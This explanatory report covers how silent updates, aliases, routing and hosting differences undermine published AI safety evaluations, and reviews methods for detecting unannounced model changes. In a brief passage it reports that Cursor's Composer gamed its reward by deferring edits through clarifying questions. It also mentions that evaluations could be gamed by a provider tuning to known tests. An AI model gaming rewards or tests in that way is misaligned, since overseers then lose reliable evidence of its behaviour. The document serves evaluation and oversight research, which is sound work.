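# Keeping evaluations valid when deployed AI models are updated continuously

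## How deployed models change and how A/B tests work

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves, usually shortly before release, and the developer publishes the results as evidence that the model is fit to use. Each result describes one version, but the developer keeps changing the product afterwards by retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions, adjusting its filters and moving traffic from one model to another. The problem is knowing when an old result still describes the system in use, and what to test again when it doesn't. Companies that run large websites have long dealt with constantly changing products, mostly by using A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions. Very little published work applies that method to AI safety, so most claims about how it would work there are inferred from its use on websites.

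OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT on 5 May 2026. Hundreds of millions of people use Instant daily, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). OpenAI published safety results the same day in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's public report on a model's testing. On a set of difficult prompts about gore, 70.3% of the model's answers stayed within OpenAI's policy, compared with 86.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant.

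OpenAI then changed GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name. On 28 May, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made the model's answers easier to read and less heavy on bullet points. On 9 June it began extending improved personalisation, which draws on a user's past chats, to free users. Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026) gives 24 June as the date of a second model update. Hall's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT's most-used model works again, details here* quotes OpenAI describing the updated model as better at understanding the intent behind a question, more reliable with complex constraints and more useful for shopping.

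The 70.3% figure may well still be about right in July, since a change aimed at bullet points has no obvious way to affect how the model handles gore. But those descriptions of the updates contain no safety scores, so a reader can't check. OpenAI cautions in the system card that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

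### Where a served system changes

The *served system* is everything that produces the answer a user gets. It includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt (instructions the provider puts before every conversation), filters, tools, hosting settings, and routing (the rules that decide which model answers). In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes to this system into three layers.

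At the model layer, the weights change through further training or through compression that makes the model cheaper to run. In October 2025, for instance, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant with training to recognise signs of emotional distress. An update meant to change the length of answers can also affect what looks like safety behaviour. In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a new version of o4-mini that was meant to improve the length of its answers, but withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

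The system layer is everything around the weights. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality by editing its system prompt. Earlier that month, it had shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning on the Standard and Light settings, and by mistake shortened the Extended setting too. It restored Extended on 4 February. For 25 days, people using Extended got less reasoning than before, so results from a December test of that setting did not apply to what they were using.

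Changes in hosting are harder to judge from outside. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers announced in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 was running about 40% faster with unchanged weights. The model itself was therefore the same, but its answers may still have changed. In September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed a bug in how they encoded images. It advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations, whereas its note on a similar fix to GPT-5.4 in March had said "No action is required."

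At the surface layer, the model a person gets depends on the product they use, their subscription plan and whether they have reached a usage limit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* contain several examples. On 6 August 2026 the company updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat window but not in Work or Codex, its products for longer tasks and for programming. In October it introduced two separate models in chat under the name "GPT-6", with GPT-6 Sol for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users. In July it replaced the fallback model, which takes over when someone reaches a usage limit and never appears in the menu.

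Abraham and Bucknall argue that current governance rules apply mainly to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the system layer. They define a *silent update* as a change that affects behaviour and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date.

### Snapshots and aliases

Developers call a model by name through an API, an interface for software. Some names uniquely identify a *snapshot*, a fixed version of the model that a developer can call again later. Others are *aliases*, stable names that the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time.

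On 13 January 2026, OpenAI switched gpt-realtime-mini, an alias for a voice model, to a snapshot dated 15 December 2025. Software that used the alias got a different model without any change to its code, while software that used the dated name gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 kept the old one. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented model releases in nineteen months under a single alias, deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

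Even the definition of an alias can change. In June 2026 OpenAI described chat-latest as pointing to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT, but from August it pointed to the newest model available to Plus and Pro users. A snapshot is much safer for testers, though it pins only the model, and the filters, routing and hosting around it can still change.

### How often updates happen

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of an overly flattering update that the company withdrew in April 2025, counts five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. Each update combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem.

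According to OpenAI, the alias chat-latest received new snapshots on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, or about one every six weeks. The list excludes changes to system prompts, thinking time and routing.

The fastest well-documented updates to a deployed model are those to Composer, which runs Cursor's coding assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (dated to March 2026 by Daily Dose of Data Science), describes retraining the model on live use by reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviours and penalises others. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights and runs a suite of tests on the new version to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, the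 new version goes live. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so an outside evaluation lasting one week could span more than thirty versions.

A model's behaviour can change a lot in such a loop. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention, but they noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. The drift was easy to see because Cursor was already counting edits, but a slow change in something nobody counts would be harder to catch.

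### What an evaluation result claims

An evaluation result describes how a particular system performed on particular tests, under particular conditions, at a particular date. The gore figure means that GPT-5.5 Instant, as it stood in early May 2026 and without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards, followed policy on 70.3% of a set of prompts that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly. The figure does not estimate how often ordinary users see gore.

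Stating the claim precisely helps to show how an update affects it. If OpenAI replaces the weights, the figure describes a model that is no longer in use. A new filter changes what reaches users but leaves the figure accurate, because OpenAI measured the model without filters. OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests at a higher reasoning effort than the model uses in ChatGPT, to find its maximum capability. If the company later raises the deployed model's reasoning effort somewhat, those results should still cover it, whereas results obtained at the ChatGPT setting might not.

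Evaluations usually assume a pause between training and use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a safety institute tests a model and writes a report, and the developer then releases that same model. The report holds until the next update. A model that learned continuously from its users would keep changing after release, so the report would no longer hold. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant whose users push back when it refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant learns that giving way satisfies people. After some months it refuses far less than it did during testing, even though nobody attacked it.

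Composer falls in between. Cursor tests each version before release and keeps it fixed while it serves users, so every version has some test results, though they may be out of date within the same day.

### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, a company splits its users at random into two groups. The control group keeps the current version and the treatment group gets the changed one. Each user stays in the same group from visit to visit. The company logs what both groups do and compares them on some metric *X*. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, define the effect of version B as a difference between two averages:

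E(B) = (mean of *X* under B) − (mean of *X* under A)

Splitting users at random makes it possible to conclude that the change caused the difference. Microsoft Office 365 customers who see more crashes are less likely to cancel, but only because heavy users see more crashes and cancel less. Comparing people who chose a new AI model from a menu with people who stayed on the old one could lead to the same mistake. Both groups also have to be measured at the same time, since users behave differently on weekends or after a news story. Kohavi and Longbotham regard releasing a change to everyone and watching the graphs as an inefficient experiment.

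In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe how an employee of Microsoft's search engine Bing suggested longer ad headlines in 2012. The idea sat in a backlog for over six months until a developer tried it in an A/B test. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly harming measures of user experience. Nobody had predicted the increase, and the effects of small changes to a model may be just as hard to judge in advance.

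Any measured difference is partly due to chance. Analysts therefore report a *confidence interval*, a range around the measured effect. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the usual 95% intervals would contain the true effect. If the interval excludes zero, analysts call the difference statistically significant.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. A common target is 80%. Power grows with the number of users, and Kohavi and Longbotham recommend at least thousands. It also varies by metric. A test with 100,000 users over two weeks might detect a 1% change in one metric but only a 3% change in another.

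Statistical power matters to readers of safety reports as much as to web companies. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the score on hateful content fell from 0.904 to 0.827 and the score on sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806. OpenAI marked only the drop on sexual content as statistically significant and described the two models as comparable on hateful content. The drop on hateful content was larger, but a larger drop can easily miss significance if its category has fewer prompts. "Comparable" here means that the test found no clear difference, and a test with low power often misses a real one.

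An *A/A test* gives both groups the same version. At 95% confidence, about one such test in twenty should show a significant difference by chance. If many more do, something is wrong with the assignment or the logging. An A/A test also shows how much a metric varies when nothing has changed. By inference, the equivalent for a safety evaluation is to run the same test twice on one snapshot. If the two scores differ by two points, a two-point gap between versions is little evidence of a real difference.

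Other tools help evaluate products that change repeatedly. An *overall evaluation criterion* (OEC) is the measure an organisation agrees on in advance for deciding whether a change is an improvement. A *long-term holdout* keeps a random group of users on an old version for months to measure the combined effect of many changes. Teams also check for *carryover effects*, which are traces an earlier version has left in users, stored data or training data that would distort a later comparison.

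AI companies already run A/B tests, and the two described here measure whether people like the product. OpenAI described testing a candidate model on a small number of users after it passed safety checks, and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage patterns. Cursor's published test of Composer 1.5 found that 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the codebase and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

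### Where the comparison with websites is weakest

Severe harms are rare, and rare events need enormous samples. The textbook formula for the number of users in each group, at 95% confidence and 80% power, is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users affected under the old and new versions. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,200 users per group. Detecting a doubling from one user in 100,000 to two takes about 2.4 million. ChatGPT has that many users. But the company would have to notice every case, and the experiment would work by letting about 47 people in the treatment group come to harm where 24 would have otherwise. Kohavi and Longbotham suggest asking whether the organisation's own standards would let it ship the change to everyone without an experiment. For a version suspected of causing serious harm the answer is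 no, so tests on written prompts have to do most of the work before any user is involved.

Open-ended output is harder to measure than clicks, which a website can log directly. Whether a long answer about medication was safe is a judgement, and the ranking of two versions can depend on how the judge works. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 50.8 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 47.9 before OpenAI corrected for the tendency of longer answers to score higher. After the correction, both scored 49.6.

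The gap is widest for testers outside the company. They can't assign users to versions, and they don't see the system prompts, filters or routing behind an answer, as Abraham and Bucknall note of their own study. They can send the same prompts on different dates, but without an old snapshot to run alongside the new one, this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. A change in the scores could come from the weights, a filter or a different model answering under the same name.

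## Whether the evaluated model is the one being served

A published safety score helps a user only if the system tested is the one answering the user's questions. People who call two systems "the same model" may mean, in increasing order of strictness, that they have the same name, are the same snapshot, run the same weights, or match in every part of the served system. Safety reports mostly identify a model by its name, the least strict of the four.

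### Four senses of "the same model"

A name can stay the same while the snapshot behind it changes. Google (2026) announced on 8 October that it now sends requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. The old name contains a version number, so it doesn't look like an alias. Sometimes the replacement is a very different model. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* (Chauvin) reports that in January 2026 Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model about twice the size. Together AI announced the change publicly, but software that used the old name kept getting answers.

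Two hosts can also offer the same release with different weights. Compression stores each weight with fewer bits, which slightly changes its value. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI served OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq, another host, did not disclose its format. A customer of both couldn't tell whether the weights matched.

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed models. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested the OpenAI snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and again a year later. Each time, the model made 5,400 decisions about how much to invest in the same startup, with only the founder's name and university varying. In 2025 it gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than those with White American names. In 2026 that gap was gone, and the advantage for graduates of elite universities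 had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37.

The nine effects Facchini measured differed significantly between the two dates when tested together, but no single effect did after accounting for the number of comparisons and for having only 36 founder names. The prompts were identical to the byte, and another run five weeks later showed no detectable change, so the larger shifts are probably more than ordinary variation between runs. But the 2025 test did not record the model name that OpenAI returned with each answer, and Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced the model itself.

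Even when the weights stay the same, the system around them can change. Facchini cites Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic relaunched on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Earlier tests of the bare model would still hold, but earlier tests of the full system would be out of date. Anthropic tells developers that the weights behind each model ID are fixed, but that it can change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* still told developers that models with the same snapshot date were identical on all platforms and did not change.

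Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give the strictest sense a formal definition. Let r(i; c) be the full configuration that answers a request to the name i in circumstances c, such as a particular date, user and region. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if

r(i; c) = s for every c in C

where s is one fixed configuration. A safety claim is *bound* if the name is stable over all the circumstances in which people will use the claim. An *unbound* claim may be perfectly true of the system somebody tested, but nobody can work out from the name which system that was.

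Ristea and Mavroudis list A/B tests among the routine practices that break this condition, because two configurations are served under the same model name during the test. An outside tester whose account was in the treatment group would be evaluating a version that most users didn't have, and would have no way of knowing.

### Differences between hosts, and between chatbot and API

The same model name can refer to different systems on the same day, depending on which company's service a customer uses. Microsoft's Azure, for example, filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, and Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. They also found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September. An evaluator who stopped testing the model in April would have missed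 nearly five months of use on Bedrock.

*The name is not the model*, a forum post from June 2026, reports a much larger difference in safety behaviour. Its author sent 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview both through Google's own API and, at the same time, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models. A panel of eleven AI models judged 57% of the answers through OpenRouter harmful, compared with 12% of those from Google. The system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

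OpenRouter's answers carried a dated version string, but the model's behaviour changed under that same string. On a simpler measure, the rate at which the model explicitly accepted requests was 57% in the first two runs and 19% in the last, twelve days after the first. The experiment tested only one model name through one intermediary, and 36 of the 100 decisions flipped between the first two runs. It shows that a gap this large can occur, but not how common such gaps are.

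The two routes refused the most dangerous requests about equally often and differed mainly on things like fraud and hacking. Some refusals also cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the prompt the author had sent. That hints at hidden instructions on one route, though the model may have invented the rule. If a hidden prompt caused the difference, checking the weights would have missed it.

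Testers mostly use the API, while most people use a chat window. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant through both, with and without web search, three times each. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, the model without search answered 85.9% correctly in the chat window and 88.5% through the API. With search, it did better in the chat window, at 84.4% compared with 80.6% through the API.

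Some of that is chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. On SafetyBench without search, two API runs disagreed on 4.3% of questions and two chat runs on 8.2%, whereas a chat run and an API run disagreed on 10.3%. The interface therefore had a modest effect beyond chance, although we have only OpenAI's naming as evidence that the two models match. The API score was a reasonable rough guide to the chatbot here, but it would be a poor way to detect a drop of two or three points after an update, because the gap between interfaces was about that big.

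The tester's own software can also be at fault. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the model received different audio from what the researchers meant to send. They recommend evaluating the full path from input to answer, including the software library that sends the request, and naming the endpoint and test date in any claim of compliance.

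### What providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall built their Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how far an outsider can connect a safety report to the model a company serves. They scored nine developers that sell API access on 29 questions, and seven hosts on four further questions. One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and logged a source and a quotation for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so it's unclear how closely a second rater would have agreed.

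| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that developers can pin | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to trace an API answer back to the evaluation of the model that gave it | 0 |

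Most of these developers clearly do test their models and publish the results, but they don't publish the connection between the results and the product. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection a *chain of custody*, a term for the unbroken record of who has handled a piece of evidence. For a model, it would link the identifier that the API returns, the snapshot in the safety report and the content policy that applied to that snapshot. None of the nine developers had a complete chain. The chatbots did worse than the APIs, as none of the seven developers that run a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot it was using. A zero on the Scorecard means that no public evidence was found, and a company may still keep good records internally.

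Anthropic came closest, reporting that it ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot. However, some of its scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate a worst case, but those scores don't describe the released model.

Even when a developer publishes a lot about a model, outsiders may be unable to match the evaluation results to the version being served. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, but it doesn't identify which dated snapshot produced them. OpenAI's API offers a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. If an auditor repeats the tests on that snapshot and gets a worse result, the served model may have deteriorated, the auditor may have run the tests differently, or the card may describe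 another snapshot. The auditor also can't look up which content policy applied, because OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service rather than particular versions.

The deepseek-chat alias has a simpler problem. DeepSeek kept the name for backward compatibility while upgrading the model behind it, so an undated safety result for "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of its ten releases. Dating the result would help a lot in this case, because readers could then look up the release in DeepSeek's notes.

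A second audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, came to much the same conclusion. None of the seven developers and six hosts it covers met its full standard for a chain of custody. The missing information included which version of the model the developer evaluated, an API identifier for the version being served, and an account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or narrow the old claims.

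The same audit includes four small experiments on safety responses that redirect a user without refusing, differences between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and changes over 30 days of repeated prompts under settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied in all four, but the researchers could not attribute the variation to a cause.

To explain a different answer on day 20 of the 30-day experiment, the researchers would need to know which system answered on each day and which one the developer originally evaluated. The public documents don't include this information. The language experiment raises another difficulty, since one unchanged system can easily behave differently in two languages. It is unclear whether the developer's safety claim was meant to cover both.

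### Naming a version and proving that it is running

Providers could solve part of the problem with little effort by all listing which snapshot each alias points to, and since when. Readers could then match an old result to a version. Such a list would help even specialists. Abraham and Bucknall at one point give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, but Anthropic says it is a snapshot, even though its name has no date.

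Some companies already disclose more than others. Together AI was the only host of the seven to disclose the numerical precision at which it ran its models. Replicate, another host, identifies each deployment by a *content hash*, a short code computed from the deployment's contents that changes whenever they do. Older versions stay available, so a tester who records the hash can call the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that closed developers could offer something similar and that the obstacle is not fundamentally technical.

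A hash still only names a version, and the customer has to trust the company that attached it to the answer. OpenAI's most detailed label, the system_fingerprint field, is supposed to identify the backend configuration behind an answer, but it settles little. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints between March and May 2026 by sending one fixed prompt, with fixed settings, to six OpenAI model names. Even the dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints each, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of any model's answers.

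Many of the 163 fingerprints may differ only in hardware or server software, since OpenAI was surely not serving 163 different models under one name. OpenAI has not documented exactly what the fingerprint field depends on. Testers would see constant changes without knowing which ones mattered, so they cannot use the field to confirm that a tested system is still in service. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated.

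To prove which system is running, the provider needs a signature it can't forge. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a method that uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer's hardware. The provider loads the model into this area and commits to its weights and configuration at the start. The hardware issues a report on what is running and ties it to a signing key, which the system uses to sign each answer. An auditor can then check that a particular configuration produced a particular answer, without seeing the weights. If the provider changes the configuration, the report changes too. For this to help with safety results, the evaluator would have to publish the report for the system it tested, so that others could compare it with the report for the system in service.

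This method requires the auditor to trust the provider to set up the hardware correctly, and a provider that controlled the whole attestation system could still cheat. The proof also covers only what the provider has committed to. If the provider attests the weights but runs its safety filter elsewhere, it can replace the filter without changing the report. Ristea and Mavroudis see cost as the main obstacle, since running commercial models this way would take suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that AI companies don't yet have.

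*Zero-knowledge proofs*, which researchers are still developing, would also let a provider prove mathematically that a model with a given hash produced an answer, without revealing the model. Both approaches need the provider to take part. If it refuses, outsiders can only test statistically whether the answers have changed, and a provider that knew the test questions could tune a new version to pass.

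### Restrictions on testing and reasons for secrecy

Terms of service may also restrict outside testers. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking, but the six clauses differ a lot. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses about competing products, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking but don't obviously rule out an academic safety test. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. Together AI, which is open about precision, also bans benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

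Facchini reviewed the terms and documentation of six companies and found no contract that guaranteed customers a stable model. The companies state their notice periods for retiring models in documentation that they can edit at any time. OpenAI's general policy is to give six months' notice, with exceptions for safety or compliance, but it gave three months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat a test on that snapshot.

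Providers have reasons to keep their configurations private. Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules on which changes companies should disclose, and they expect resistance because the rules would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and make it harder to change products quickly. A provider could add that publishing its filters and system prompts would help people evade them and rivals copy them. These seem like good reasons for hiding a configuration's contents, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding an identifier such as a hash, which shows that something has changed without revealing what.

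There is also a case for not telling every user about every change. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use that term for situations in which expert users can't say why a system now gives a different answer to the same input. Sometimes nobody has recorded the relevant information, or it is buried where the user won't find it in time. In other cases the user has it but can't understand it, or has no time to read it, like a doctor in an emergency. More notices would make that last problem worse. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore want providers to alert users only to changes above thresholds that would differ between groups of users.

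Their main concern is people who rely on a system for decisions, for example in medicine. Testers also need to know about small changes, because a change too minor to interest a doctor may still explain why a safety score moved. A provider could serve both groups by publishing a complete log of versions and sending users only the few notices that affect their work. The log would show a tester that the system had changed between two evaluations, though not necessarily why a particular answer had changed.

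## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

Outsiders who can't see a provider's version log can still send the same prompts on two dates and compare the answers. The difficulty is that a model's answers vary even when nothing about it has changed, so the tester has to judge whether a difference is bigger than the usual variation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard problem in statistics, the two-sample test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the API gives answer *y* to prompt *x* on the first date, and Q(y | x) the same probability on the second. The *null hypothesis* is that nothing changed:

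H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every answer y and every prompt x in the test

The tester can't see these probabilities, so they calculate how much the two sets of sampled answers differ. They then calculate a *p-value*, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if H₀ were true. A p-value below a level chosen in advance, often 5%, counts as evidence of a change. H₀ covers only the prompts in the test, so a model that changed only on other prompts would still satisfy it.

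### Why identical requests get different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score z, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice is. As T approaches zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, so at T = 0 the same prompt ought to give the same answer every time.

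On commercial services, repeating a prompt often doesn't produce the same answer. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. But rounding alone doesn't make answers vary. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a graphics chip repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gets exactly the same result each time.

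At temperature zero, answers to the same prompt vary mainly because of other people's requests. Servers process requests in batches, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch changes how the chip splits up its sums. The model's scores for possible next tokens therefore shift slightly with the load on the server. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 completions were the same.

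### An early comparison of test scores

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The snapshots were named versions, so the study didn't detect an unannounced update, but it drew wide attention as evidence that GPT-4 was getting worse. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

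In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that the test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers used only primes, 500 in all. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero, though neither could tell the two kinds of number apart. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost any ability.

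Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the fall became 84.0% to 51.1%. Their breakdown of the answers shows where the two averages come from:

| GPT-4 snapshot | Primes identified correctly | Composites identified correctly | All 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June score is about what a model would get by answering "composite" every time. The March version did clearly better, so on these numbers the critique goes a little too far. Narayanan and Kapoor used harder composites, with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about four in five composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could probably spot many of those. It also wrote out its reasoning, averaging 638 characters per answer, while the June version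 averaged 3.9 even though the prompt asked it to think step by step. The June version may well have kept the ability and needed a different prompt to show it.

The code results have a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed. The change was still a failure for developers whose software ran the output directly.

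Safety behavior also changed. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the two versions. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, much like an A/A test, and found that 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The change between versions was much larger than the variation within either.

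### Model equality testing

A test score reduces each answer to right or wrong, so it misses changes that don't affect the score. Gao and colleagues compare the text of answers from two sources. To look for a change over time, the tester compares an API today with the same API on an earlier date. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects roughly ten answers to each from each source. The similarity k of any two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token.

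The distance between the two samples is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

MMD = (average k within the first sample) + (average k within the second) − 2 × (average k between them)

If nothing has changed, answers from different dates should resemble each other about as much as answers from the same date, and the distance should be close to zero. For example, if two answers from the same date agree at 12 positions on average, but two from different dates agree at only 9, the distance before rescaling is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

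To find out whether a distance of 6 is large, the tester can use a *permutation test*. The tester pools the answers, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and recalculates the distance, then repeats this many times. If nothing changed, the dates are arbitrary labels and the real distance should be typical of the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

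In simulations on models with compressed weights or hidden watermarks in their text, the test had a median power of 77.4% with ten answers per prompt. It also detected fine-tuning on subjects the prompts didn't cover. After Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on programming examples, its continuations of Wikipedia passages changed enough for the test to detect. A monitor can therefore use a few ordinary prompts to reveal training aimed at something else.

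Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies were serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights. The result sometimes depended on the prompts. Fireworks AI's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on coding and chat prompts. The distance between the two distributions was a poor guide to quality, since it correlated only moderately with differences in coding accuracy (R² = 0.392).

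Each audit cost less than a dollar, but repeating it every hour on hundreds of endpoints would be expensive.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the token the model chose. These *log-probabilities* contain much more information than the chosen token. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 58%, the model will usually still choose it, but its reported log-probability changes immediately.

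Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use this to make monitoring very cheap. Their prompt is the single letter "x", and they ask for one token in reply. They repeat the request N times for each of the two periods and record the log-probabilities of the top tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. If a token drops out of the list in one reply, they fill the gap with the lowest value in that reply. For each token i they average the values in each period, giving ā₁(i) and ā₂(i), and then take the average gap across all n tokens:

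S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|

The values vary from one request to the next because of server load, so S is never exactly zero. As in model equality testing, a permutation test gives the p-value, here from B shuffles of the 2N replies:

p = (number of shuffles with S at least as large as the real S) / B

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it for between 1 and 512 steps, removing a fraction of its weights, or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models, producing 290 variants. Each method's score is its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

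| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Repeated benchmark | Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

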